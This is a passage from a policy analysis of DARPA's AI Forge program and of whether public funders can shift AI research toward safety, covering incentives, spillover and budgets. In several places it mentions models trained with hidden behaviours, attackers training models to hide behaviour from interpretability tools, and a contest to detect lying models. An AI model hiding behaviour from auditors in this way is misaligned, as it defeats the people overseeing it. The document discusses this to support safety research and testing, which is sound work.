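Outsiders have shaped DARPA programs before. A Pentagon official started the work on stealth aircraft, and Newell's study group set the target for speech recognition. The speech target was numerical, though, and AI Forge's program manager, Matthew Marge, would have a harder time judging whether a team had met its challenge.

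### What agreement gains and what it screens out

The companies at the workshop could help DARPA find problems that nobody is working on. An ARPA-E program director has to infer such gaps from blank stares, whereas the largest AI developers know what they have chosen not to fund. But they also have reasons to give DARPA a slanted account, because they keep some research secret and benefit if the government pays for work they would otherwise have to do themselves.

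Involving the agencies could help move the research into use, because the chief AI officers represent the likely users, and GAO's study of DARPA found that user demand mattered a great deal for such transitions.

In *Frontier AI for National Security*, a talk to researchers in August, Marge (2026) said that companies have enormous computing power but a narrow focus, while universities have broad interests but little computing power. AI Forge is meant to fund work that needs both.

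The main drawback is that the people who will do the research had little part in choosing the questions. DARPA's account of the workshop mentions companies and government officials but no universities. DARPA asked universities about their abilities in June, on the day it published the questions. Schmidt Sciences, a private funder, consulted academics, companies and nonprofits for its agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), and accepts proposals that match none of its listed questions if they serve the same scientific aim.

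When participants have to agree on a list of questions, they also tend to drop any that one of them would find awkward. None of the 15 challenges covers which military tasks people should keep away from AI, or who should be able to stop a company from releasing a model. An AI company or a defense agency might reasonably prefer not to fund research on either question. Nobody has published a record of what the workshop rejected, so it is impossible to say whether anyone proposed such questions.

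In one case the report settles a safety question before the research starts. Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use, lets the system adapt quickly but also lets an enemy slowly corrupt it with misleading data. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks teams to make the practice secure. A team that suspected the practice could not be made secure enough for some missions would have to present its work as something else.

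Two of the control challenges similarly call for safeguards that do not degrade the mission. A safeguard that prevented rare disasters but slowed a system by a third might not qualify, although DARPA accepts elsewhere in the report that security and performance have to be traded off. A manager designing a program alone could make the same choices, but could reverse them after one good argument. A consensus among eight companies and more than 15 agencies is harder to change.

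### Three challenges in detail

The control challenges concern how people can direct, limit and correct AI systems as they become more capable. The interpretability challenges begin with the causes of a model's decisions. Many current methods find only correlations. Suppose a model flags ships that may be smuggling weapons, and researchers notice that one internal signal is strong whenever a ship has switched off its tracking device. If they suppress the signal and the model still flags those ships, the model may be relying on something else, such as the country of registration.

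Even this test can mislead, because a neural network may carry the same information in several places, and another signal may take over when researchers suppress the first. DARPA also wants to know how a mechanism will behave under stress and how it changes during use. A sensible test would have teams predict how the model will respond to a specified change in its internal signals, on ships it has not seen. A team that had only trained a copy of the model would probably fail, because the copy need not work the same way internally.

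Another challenge concerns failures that appear only after many steps, when investigators have no access to the model's internals. For example, an AI agent planning supplies for a military base might record a distance in miles as kilometers at step 12, then order too little fuel at step 390. Investigators could replay the task from step 12 with the distance corrected.

One replay would be weak evidence, because an agent may act differently each time. Suppose it orders too little fuel in 60 percent of replays with the mistake and in 20 percent of replays without it. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 25 replays of each version. Checking 400 steps one at a time would take around 10,000 replays, and at the usual statistical standard, chance alone would make about ten harmless steps look like causes. A useful tool would have to narrow the search first, perhaps by changing large blocks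 of steps. DARPA also wants continuous monitoring and records that nobody can dispute, so that investigators can work out who or what was responsible.

The last interpretability challenge is to evaluate scientific results from AI systems that know more than the experts checking them. A computer can check a proof, but nobody can quickly check whether a proposed alloy will resist corrosion for 20 years. DARPA suggests combining expert opinion, experiments and automated judges, and asks for ways to test the judges.

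Testing the judges is the difficult part. Suppose 200 of an AI system's 1,000 results are wrong, and a judge accepts all the sound ones. If it catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, about 2 percent of the accepted results are wrong. If it catches only half, about 11 percent are wrong. An agency might measure a 90 percent catch rate on errors planted in published papers, then find that the system's own mistakes are subtler. TrojAI's testers had a similar problem, because the way they planted behavior affected how easily anyone could find it.

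This last challenge clearly aims to advance AI capabilities. DARPA says it seeks to advance AI systems that can plan and carry out research, and lists artificial intelligence among the fields they might study. A reliable way to judge AI-generated research would help people avoid bad results. It would also help developers train AI systems to do better research, much as a proof checker helps them train AI systems to do better mathematics.

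### How the forum works

AI Forge funds its research through a forum of universities, companies and government agencies. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers it, and the governing council selects the projects. Companies supply computing power and credits for using their models, while agencies supply data and examples of military problems, according to Marge. In return, the companies get early software, intellectual property and access to potential recruits.

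Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. National laboratories are excluded, but a university can bring in industry partners with Riverside's approval. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each university can submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If a university submits several, reviewers read only the first valid one.

The limit keeps the reviewing manageable and gives small universities the same chance as large ones. But a university with 20 strong AI groups has to choose among them before DARPA sees their ideas. If its administrators choose the proposal that the fewest colleagues object to, AI Forge will lose some of the unusual ideas that a program manager's discretion is supposed to protect. Universities can partly get around this, because their researchers may join another university's team without using their own university's slot.

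Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents and spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project. Other foreign researchers can take part, but they need approval before the team presents its proposal. Many doctoral students in AI come from abroad, so this rule may exclude some capable people or delay their teams.

DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more lasting up to a year, with several awards annually. For the first cycle, the forum capped budgets at $1.5 million, excluding computing, and set the length at 12 months. A project at that cap would spend about twice as much per year as the average ARPA-E project.

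If "several" means six, the awards would cost $9 million a year at that cap, or about 0.2 percent of DARPA's budget. At least nine of the original 15 challenges would get no project in the first year, and few would have two teams whose methods could be compared. DARPA's AI Quantified program has a more conventional design. Some of its teams develop mathematical guarantees and a separate team, led by the software company Kitware, tests them, according to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*. AI Forge plans to include shared testing facilities, but its published rules require only that teams demonstrate their results to the governing council.

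Access to models may limit the interpretability work most. In the first cycle, teams use models through the cloud, and the rules do not guarantee access to the internal signals of companies' best models. Researchers would need those signals for the ship example. Without them, they would have to study models that anyone can download and hope the findings carry over to the companies' models. The challenge on long-running failures avoids this problem because it does not require internal access.

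Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source license, which lets anyone use them, including companies that took no part. The work must also qualify as fundamental research, which the government normally lets researchers publish, so an enemy can read about the defenses. DARPA evidently thinks wide use is worth that risk, and most of the military's software suppliers could not use the results if they were secret.

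### Progress by late 2026

Universities had three weeks to answer the June request for information, and nearly 130 did, according to DARPA. The request surveyed their abilities, and no money depended directly on the answers. The forum then invited abstracts for the first cycle, which has since closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. After that call, the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Even a project that started in autumn 2026 would not finish until autumn 2027.

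The organizers had already rewritten the agenda for the second cycle and promised a schedule for October 23. The new list has nine challenges under four headings. Interpretability has two challenges instead of five, one on predicting failures and one on establishing their causes. Judging scientific results moved to a new heading, AI assurance, which also covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The organizers added oversight of AI systems that do research by themselves to the control heading.

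A shorter list suits the small number of awards, and the new control challenge addresses a problem that was becoming more urgent as AI systems took on more research. But the organizers made these changes before any project had published a result, so they must have relied on outside developments and the participants' opinions. If they rewrite the list every six months and projects last 12 months, teams will usually finish under a different agenda from the one they applied to. This is harmless if the new wording covers the same problem, but more serious if a team needs a second grant and its problem is no longer on the list.

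### Whether these problems lack a commercial payoff

DARPA says industry neglects its challenges because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", and one of Marge's slides reads "The market will not solve this organically". This is partly true, since few customers outside government need an AI system that keeps working while a foreign army attacks it. But other challenges have obvious commercial uses. A law firm wants an AI agent to keep one client's files out of another's case, much as an intelligence agency wants it to keep secret material out of unclassified reports.

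AI companies also gain from joining. DARPA tells them that they can build credibility in national security, help shape how people verify AI systems and draw on university talent. These are commercial benefits, even if they take time. AI Forge probably adds the most in research that companies have little reason to publish, such as tests that would let buyers compare rival models or would expose a weakness in all of them.

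The agencies at the workshop could also create the missing financial incentive for companies to fund some of this research by favoring interpretable AI when they buy systems. The Federation of American Scientists has argued that agencies should do this, especially for high-stakes uses.

### Whether reliable military AI is safer

AI Forge can be counted as safety research because armed forces already use AI, and a system that resists manipulation and asks for help when it is unsure is less likely to kill someone by mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* treats opaque and unpredictable AI as a security risk in its own right. Teams publish their tools, so a hospital or a power company could use them too. DARPA also wants the control research to help people keep authority over future systems more capable than today's, which is among the hardest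 and most important problems in AI safety.

The case against is that people use AI for more dangerous work when it is more reliable. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 supply decisions a month for a military unit and gets ten wrong. If better methods cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and commanders then trust the system with 50,000 decisions a month, it will make 50 mistakes a month.

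Whether this is worse depends on whether people made the other 49,000 decisions before. If they did and got 1 in 200 wrong, they made 245 mistakes a month, so the total has fallen from 255 to 50. If nobody made them because the unit lacked the staff, 40 of the 50 mistakes are new. The new decisions may also matter more than the old ones, especially if some are about whom to attack.

AI Forge's founding hypothesis is that its research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, so DARPA cannot easily argue that the military would expand its use of AI at the same rate without the program. The NSF's Erwin Gianchandani said at the launch that the program would propel "advancements in AI capabilities", according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). If the hypothesis is right, the program causes some of the extra use and some of the harm that comes with it.

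The military purpose also narrows the meaning of safety. DARPA defines AI control as building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which in a war means the intent of one side's operators. A drone that always hits the target its operator chose meets this definition even if the operator chose badly. Control research of this kind reduces accidents and the danger that a system will escape everyone's control, but it does little to protect people whom an operator harms deliberately or carelessly.

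On balance, most of the challenges would be worth funding under a civilian safety program, and the defense mission probably secured money that a program with "safety" in its name would not have received in 2025. The mission most strongly influenced the agenda's assumptions, especially that agencies should use more AI and that safeguards should not get in the way. How much safer the results make anyone will depend on how they are used, which AI Forge does not control. The participating agencies could at least track the effect by recording, for each system that uses the program's methods, how many more tasks they gave it, who did those tasks before and how often it failed.

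## Whether an agency can shift the balance from capability to safety

AI Forge's organizers expect its research to speed up the adoption of AI, so its effect on safety depends partly on what else it speeds up, as with any safety program. A mission agency can spend its whole budget on safety research without making AI safer if the money replaces work that companies were about to do or if the results help developers build more capable models.

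### Speeding up protection

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem differential technological development. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that governments could influence which technologies came first. He therefore advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies.

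*Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, describes three kinds of technology that governments and other funders can favor to reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology less harmful, defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes do the same job at lower risk. Governments have already taken this approach with low-emission energy, deliberately advancing it ahead of dirtier alternatives.

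The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues judge that both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. In *Differential technology development* (2022), an early version of their paper, they called the idea a "principle" of responsible innovation. In a later title they used the weaker term "consideration."

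David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed in 1980 that people can steer a technology most easily when they know least about its effects. In 2023, the physicist Michael Nielsen objected that making today's AI models follow instructions and avoid embarrassing mistakes also makes them more profitable and more acceptable to governments, which brings in money for building more dangerous systems.

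A research agency can also follow only half of Bostrom's advice, because it has no power to slow anyone down. Companies may not slow down voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

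### A larger share or a smaller shortfall

"Shifting the balance" can mean two things, and a program can achieve one while setting back the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field gains 1 unit of safety and 10 units of capability a year, and that each unit of capability needs 0.6 units of safety to keep its risks under control. The field then needs 6 units of safety a year and falls 5 short. An agency now launches a safety program that adds 1 unit of safety and, through spillover, 2 units of capability.

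| | Safety | Capability | Safety's share of progress | Safety needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 1 | 10 | 9% | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Program with 2 units of spillover | 2 | 12 | 14% | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Program with 1 unit of spillover | 2 | 11 | 15% | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Program that cuts the need per unit to 0.55 | 1 | 10 | 9% | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The program with 2 units of spillover raises safety's share by half, so an official could truthfully report that the balance had shifted toward safety. But the shortfall grows, because 2 units of capability require 1.2 units of safety and the program supplies only 1. In this model, any program that adds fewer than 10 units of capability per unit of safety raises safety's share, but it reduces the shortfall only if it adds fewer than about 1.7.

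The last row shows the reverse. A cheap, reliable test that every company adopts might add little to the count of safety research while making each new capability easier to control. Safety's share would stay the same, but the shortfall would shrink more than under the program with the least spillover.

An agency can measure the share, at least within its own budget, so officials will be tempted to aim for it. The people at risk care about the shortfall, but nobody knows whether the true requirement is 0.6, 0.06 or 6. The model also leaves out the help that capable AI systems give safety researchers. If each unit of capability also produced 0.1 units of safety, the program with 2 units of spillover would break even. A real program's outcome depends on how much of its safety work would not have happened otherwise, where its researchers come from and how much capability it adds.

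### Whether the work would happen anyway

In a statute that Azoulay and colleagues quote, Congress told ARPA-E to fund areas that industry is "not likely to undertake because of technical and financial uncertainty." An agency can more easily check whether a company is working on a topic now than whether it would have started next year.

Evidence from medicine suggests that grants often add less research than they seem to. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. They suggest this is because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

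The same may now be true of AI safety, because private donors have become much more generous. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments that one nonprofit received in 2025. Another nonprofit, Resolution, won $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving six weeks after their first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A strong team that loses an agency's competition today has more places to seek funding than it had a few years ago.

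Companies also pay for safety research themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for the week of July 13 to 20. The estimate covers one week at one company, and Anthropic itself decided what to count as safety. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures and expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

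When a grant pays for safety work that a company was about to do, it can increase the shortfall in safety. Suppose the agency in the model pays for 1 unit of safety with no spillover, but a company would have produced half of it anyway, so the agency adds only 0.5. If the company then moves the freed researchers to capability work and they produce 1 unit there, the field needs 0.6 more safety and the shortfall grows by 0.1.

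An agency therefore adds most by funding work that companies have no plans to do. Resolution argues that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that these are unlikely to justify confidence in a very capable system before somebody trains it. Resolution competes with those companies for researchers, so it has an interest in making this argument. But OpenAI makes a milder version of the same point. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organization can ensure that advanced AI is safe, and that OpenAI wants to support conceptual work outside the leading companies.

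### What it costs to move researchers

Money for safety does little unless researchers move to safety problems. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Harvard economist Kyle Myers compared the subjects of NIH's targeted funding calls with scientists' earlier work to measure how far they would move from their usual topics for a given amount of money. Even a small change of direction took a substantial sum. However, the targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, and Myers estimated that this might more than make up for the extra cost.

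Biomedical scientists often have to replace equipment, cell lines or animals to change topic. AI researchers can sometimes keep the same computers and models, so switching may be easier for them, though they still need time to learn which safety questions matter. An agency can also make switching easier by stating problems broadly, which lets researchers choose the change that is easiest for them. The evidence from the Air Force favored broadly stated problems over specified products.

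The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to shift research toward safety with a fund called the Alignment Project. The fund supports work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to a team that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape people's behavior. They will apply the same tools to AI systems, for example to study how a system behaves when its designers choose what it remembers.

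The number of applications suggests that plenty of researchers want to do this work for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It doesn't show how many of them would have changed topic without the money, or how many of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants went ahead with the work anyway.

A grant's effect also depends on what the researchers were doing before. Drawing someone away from capability research reduces that work as well as adding to safety research, but agencies rarely recruit such people. Resolution says it pays well above academic and nonprofit rates but will not match the shares that leading AI companies offer. An agency's grants will mostly attract academics from neighboring fields, plus some people who already work on safety, whose move adds much less.

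Researchers who must put a lot of work into changing topic need some assurance that funding for the new topic will last. When AISI announced the 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that the institute is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A mathematician who spent a year learning the field in order to apply has reason to be annoyed, and others may be less willing to make the same effort.

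### How much safety work adds to capability

Research funded for one purpose often leads to inventions in other areas. In a 2022 study of Department of Energy grants to small firms, Myers and Lauren Lanahan found that for every patent the winners produced, others produced about three more by learning from the winners' work. Many of these were in technologies quite different from the grant's subject. In a 2019 study of NIH funding, Pierre Azoulay and three co-authors found that about half of the resulting private patents concerned a different disease from the one funded.

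Economists usually count this as a benefit, but it is a risk for a program meant to favor safety over capability. The effect is large enough that spillover of more than 1.7 units per unit of safety is quite plausible. However, neither study covers AI, and work on one safety problem can also spill over to another.

One grant from the Alignment Project shows how safety funding could also advance capability. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a method of training AI models whose results should be easier to predict, which might let developers steer a model away from undesirable solutions. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If a company spent $10 billion a year on training and the change saved 1 percent, it would save $100 million a year, nearly three times the funding for the whole Alignment Project.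 The Stanford research could still be worth funding, but the value of its effect on capability might be much larger than its grant.

Some reported safety progress is simply capability progress. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability, meaning broad knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability and with the amount of computing used in training. They warn that developers could present an ordinary capability improvement as a safety advance.

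Suppose a team reports that its model scores 75 on a safety benchmark, against 60 for last year's model. If a model larger than last year's would have scored 72 without the team's method, the method accounts for 3 points of the gain and the extra computing for the other 12. Industry would have produced those 12 points without the agency's money, so the agency's funding added only 3.

A benchmark whose scores rise with capability may still measure real gains in safety, since a model that misunderstands fewer instructions probably causes fewer accidents. But a funder can use the correlation to identify progress that will happen without public money. Ren and colleagues propose to define safety research by goals that researchers can separate from general capability in the data. Applied strictly, that definition could exclude useful work that improves both, such as better ways to supervise a model.

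Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, found that spillover also matters when an AI company divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company that commits to a fixed share for safety before knowing how well safety research will work gives up little, unless the safety work also advances capability.

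Advances in capability can also help safety research, which is a reason to worry less about spillover. Resolution was founded partly because AI models had recently become good enough at mathematics and coding to do useful alignment research. Its founders are not confident that this will work in time, because models make mistakes that are hard to catch in work that requires judgment. ARIA's open verification tools could advance both safety and capability.

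### Public money and company money in 2026

Companies spend far more on AI than any agency spends on making it safe. The table compares the main public programs and two philanthropic awards with one company's spending on computing. Pounds are converted at the rate implied by OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, which was $7.5 million or £5.6 million.

| Funding | Amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
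| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | $36 million |
| AISI's grants for protecting society's systems, at most | £4 million | $5 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, whole program | £59 million | $79 million |
| Extra money for AISI, announced October 2026 | £120 million | $161 million |
| AI Forge, one year, if it funds six projects at the first-cycle cap | | $9 million |
| FAR.AI, commitments made in 2025 | | over $30 million |
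| Resolution, one grant | | $160 million |
| Anthropic, computing and infrastructure, July to September 2026 | | nearly $10,000 million |

UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* is the source for the smaller AISI grants, and describes 20 awards of up to £200,000. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the amount of extra funding for the institute, which will pay for its own testing and research. About a third of Resolution's grant depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The figure for Anthropic's spending comes from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI.

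The five public rows add up to about $290 million. Anthropic spends that much on computing in under three days, and as much as the whole Alignment Project in about eight hours. The total overstates public funding for safety in some ways, since it includes all of Safeguarded AI, much of which now pays for cybersecurity, and gifts from companies and charities to the Alignment Project. It leaves out other safety-related programs at DARPA and IARPA, but adding a few of those would not change the comparison much.

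Most of a company's computing serves customers, so a fairer comparison is with its safety research. Anthropic's 6 percent covers only computing used for research and development. If research and development used a fifth of the company's computing, safety would have received about $120 million worth in one quarter, more than three times the Alignment Project's funding. This estimate leaves out salaries, and OpenAI, Google and other companies have safety teams too.

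The gap is also widening. Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold, by You's estimate. A safety program whose budget stayed level for a year would shrink to a quarter of its size relative to Anthropic's computing spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. In the model, if the field's yearly gain in capability rose from 10 units to 11, the extra need for safety would cancel more than half of what the agency's program supplied.

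A research agency cannot outspend companies, so it can shift the balance from capability to safety only if its money has effects that company spending does not.

### How a small funder could matter

A small funder can bring researchers together early, and other funders can support them later. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at AISI, whose alignment team ran a fund called the Alignment Project. He and others from the team have since founded Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a research nonprofit. Resolution's first grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Irving had already worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so AISI can't take credit for his expertise, but it gave the group a place to work together outside a company.

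This is also a loss for the institute, which must replace the people who knew how to run such a fund. The field probably gains, though, because those people still work on safety and now have more money. An evaluation that counted only the output of AISI's own staff would leave out that gain.

Resolution's founding also leaves agencies an opportunity to train researchers. Resolution says that experienced researchers are scarce, that its own hiring may worsen the shortage, and that it does not plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring. A postdoctoral position costs little compared with a computing cluster, and an agency that paid for 50 postdocs could increase the supply of researchers on which every other funder depends.

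Shared tests can also make a small sum go further. AISI publishes Inspect, a software framework for evaluating AI models. Other national safety institutes and independent evaluators already use it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A new evaluation firm that can start with free, well-tested software needs less money to enter the market, and buyers can more easily compare results from firms that use the same software. In the model, this resembles the last row of the table, because it lowers the cost of controlling each new AI model.

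But AISI has no legal power to demand models, so its early testing depends on the goodwill of companies and of the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also argue that AISI should not become a research funder, because this would overstretch its technical staff. They would prefer that it work with ARIA on neglected problems, such as verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. That division of labor has some merit, because choosing and managing projects takes a lot of time and ARIA's program directors do it full time. But the Alignment Project could give its grantees support from researchers who work on alignment every day, which few funders can offer.

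A small funder can also pay for research whose results companies would not welcome. Resolution chose to stay independent partly so it could speak out if its research showed alignment was harder than people hoped. An agency could fund attempts to prove that a popular safety method fails, and one convincing proof might redirect far more money than the agency spent.

Pooling money helps with scale but weakens this advantage. The Alignment Project started with just over £15 million and raised another £12 million from new partners, including Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's gift makes up about a fifth of the fund. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals, and nothing suggests that OpenAI influenced their decisions. Still, a fund that relies on AI companies for its growth might hesitate to pay researchers to show that those companies' methods do not work.

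### The case for steering and the case against it

The case for deliberately steering research toward safety begins with companies' incentives. AI companies bear only part of the damage their systems might do, and one that spends heavily on safety risks falling behind a rival that does not. A public agency does not compete with these companies, so it can pay for work that benefits them all equally and that no single company has much reason to fund.

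Supporters can also argue that timing matters. In Gan's model, an early shift of computing power from serving customers to safety research cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, and the model moves computing power within a company, which no agency can do. The results are better evidence for starting safety work early, wherever it takes place, than for any particular grant.

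Safety research that companies ignore now may be essential when a law, an insurer or an accident changes their minds. The most discouraging objection to funding it is that companies will not use the results. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders told Axios the race for supremacy in AI may be impossible to reconcile with safety. If so, companies will not adopt safeguards that slow their products. This may well be true of expensive safeguards. But a government cannot require a test that nobody has built, and a bank cannot ask its supplier for a proof that nobody knows how to write.

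Critics also doubt that officials can tell safety research from capability research in advance, with good reason given the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined. But an agency does not need to sort projects perfectly, and some are easy to tell apart, such as a detector for planted flaws and a method for faster training. Officials will make mistakes on projects in between, such as Silverstein and Ganguli's, and any precise figure for the spillover from such a project would be a guess.

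Nielsen's objection that safety work makes AI easier to sell is the hardest to answer. Defenders of a small program may reply that companies will sell their models with or without a £450,000 grant, the Alignment Project's average. But a program too small to speed up capability may also be too small to improve safety, so anyone who claims that its good effects are large and its bad ones negligible has to explain the difference.

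The best argument that an agency can shift the balance is that it can fund neglected work. Thousands of people already work on making models faster and more useful, so one more grant for that work changes little. Where almost nobody is working, the same grant may pay for most of a year's progress. This argument supports funding tests that companies would rather not face, or theory that they have set aside. It does not support grants for safety problems that also bother paying customers, because there the agency is one small funder among many and the spillover goes to capability work, the most crowded part of the field.

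A mission agency steers research whenever it chooses a problem, so some people's objection that officials should not decide which kinds of knowledge arrive first would apply to all of its choices. A narrower and more serious objection is that an agency with the power to favor safety today can favor something else after an election, as the energy cancellations of 2025 showed. Researchers who moved to safety for its grants would then face the difficulty of moving back, and many of them would probably take jobs at the companies.

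## Selection and stopping rules for a program meant to favor safety

A program manager can write rules for choosing, testing and ending projects before making any awards, to guard against capability spillover and paying for work that companies would do anyway. A hypothetical four-year, $40 million interpretability program shows what such rules might require.

### The program and its budget

Suppose the goal is a tool that helps an outside auditor find behavior in an AI model that its developer has not disclosed or does not know about. A bank could hire such an auditor before buying a model.

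| Part of the program | Award | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight teams | $0.75 million each | Months 1–12 | $6 million |
| Four teams | $3 million each | Months 13–30 | $12 million |
| Two teams | $6 million each | Months 31–48 | $12 million |
| Independent testers | | Months 1–48 | $6 million |
| Reserve | | | $4 million |

The small early awards let the manager try several approaches. If each had a one in ten chance of working, funding eight teams would give a 57 percent chance of at least one success, against 34 percent for four. These figures hold only if the approaches succeed or fail independently, so the manager should avoid funding eight versions of one idea. Ending the program after the first phase would cost about $7.5 million, including a quarter of the testers' money.

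Outside reviewers would advise on proposals, and the manager would choose, give written reasons and publish how many awards went against the reviewers' advice. One reason Schmidt Sciences gives for turning down proposals for its trustworthy AI program is that some applicants do not state what anyone would learn if the project failed. Most of the eight teams in this program will probably fail, so each should explain in advance what its failure would rule out.

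The reserve could go to a team that makes much more progress than the others. Ammann's cybersecurity call at ARIA allows extra money for teams whose work is ready for a more intensive push toward use.

### Asking what else the work would speed up

Applicants would answer Heilmeier's eight questions and also say what else their work would speed up. This would make them consider capability spillover while they can still change the design. The closest precedent is a question Matheny added at IARPA, which asks about misuse and how to prevent it, according to The Learning Agency.

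Applicants can support their answers with data. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers measure and report how much a method improves a safety score and how much it changes general ability. Both measurements matter in work on truthfulness, for example, because making a model more accurate clearly advances capability, while making it more honest about what it believes advances capability much less.

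NSF ran the $20 million call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) with two philanthropic funders. The call excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its standard performance.

Applicants will soon learn which answers reviewers like. The question can also miss the spillover most likely to come from interpretability. A tool that shows why a model gets arithmetic wrong doesn't itself improve the model, so testing the model before and after would show no gain. The gain comes when a developer later uses the explanation to improve training. The agency therefore has to measure spillover again once the tools exist.

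### Asking companies what they will do anyway

Before the call opens, and every nine months afterward, the manager would ask each leading AI company whether it is building a similar tool, when it expects to finish, and whether outsiders will be able to use it. The last answer matters most, because the bank's auditor can't use a tool that a company keeps to itself. The manager would ask the companies separately and in confidence, since a group discussion could hide their disagreements.

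DARPA consulted eight companies together when it designed AI Forge to complement commercial research without duplicating it. ARIA formed its view of what companies would do much later, shortly before applications closed for the £18 million award it canceled.

Companies may hide their plans, a risk that DARPA also took with AI Forge. They may also exaggerate their plans to keep the government out, or change them later. The manager could treat each answer as a dated forecast, check it a year later, and give less weight to companies that had been wrong. The agency would not have this record when it chose the first eight teams, but the record could help at month 30, when the agency decides on the two largest awards.

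### Testing tools on unseen models

The testers would train models to have hidden behaviors, such as favoring one company's products, and give the models to auditors who don't know what to look for. Some auditors would use a team's tool and others would not. The tool's gain would be the difference in how often the two groups find the hidden behaviors.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors for this kind of test and uses AI agents as the auditors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly compares how well an AI agent predicts a model's behavior with and without a tool.

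The groups with and without the tool must use equally capable auditors, because AI agents improve quickly. Suppose an agent finds the behavior in 40 percent of models without the tool and 55 percent with it. A year later, a newer agent finds it in 55 percent without the tool and 62 percent with it. The team could report that its result with the tool rose from 55 to 62 percent, although the tool's contribution fell from 15 points to 7.

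The testers should also check whether the gain simply reflects the agents' general ability. *Safetywashing* combines 12 ability tests into one score for each model, then calculates how closely that score correlates with results on a safety benchmark. It treats a correlation below 40 percent as low. MT-Bench, a conversation test that people have used to measure alignment, reached 78.7 percent, close to the 81.5 percent correlation between math scores on the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams.

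Hidden behaviors that testers plant may be too easy to find. *AuditBench* warns that narrow extra training can change a small, readable part of a model, while behavior that develops in ordinary training may be more spread out. How testers plant the behavior also matters, as it did in TrojAI. The program should therefore include some models whose odd behavior arose naturally. Testers would have to find that behavior through slow study, there would be few such models, and an auditor who found a real fault that the testers had missed might be marked wrong.

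### Paying attackers separately from builders

Some of the testers would try to defeat the tools, for example by training a model to hide its behavior from them. Builders who design their own tests may, even unintentionally, choose ones they can pass. DARPA hired outside attackers for HACMS, and ARIA's cybersecurity program doesn't let any organization both build and attack. It gives builders research funding and pays attackers under a service contract for the work they deliver in each cycle.

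Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* describes a smaller example from interpretability, a 2026 competition to detect when AI models lie. Teams that design the test cases receive $10,000 to start and another $15,000 if they meet an agreed specification, and they must keep the cases private until the competition ends. According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability*, the builders must reveal deceptive behavior that they did not know about in advance.

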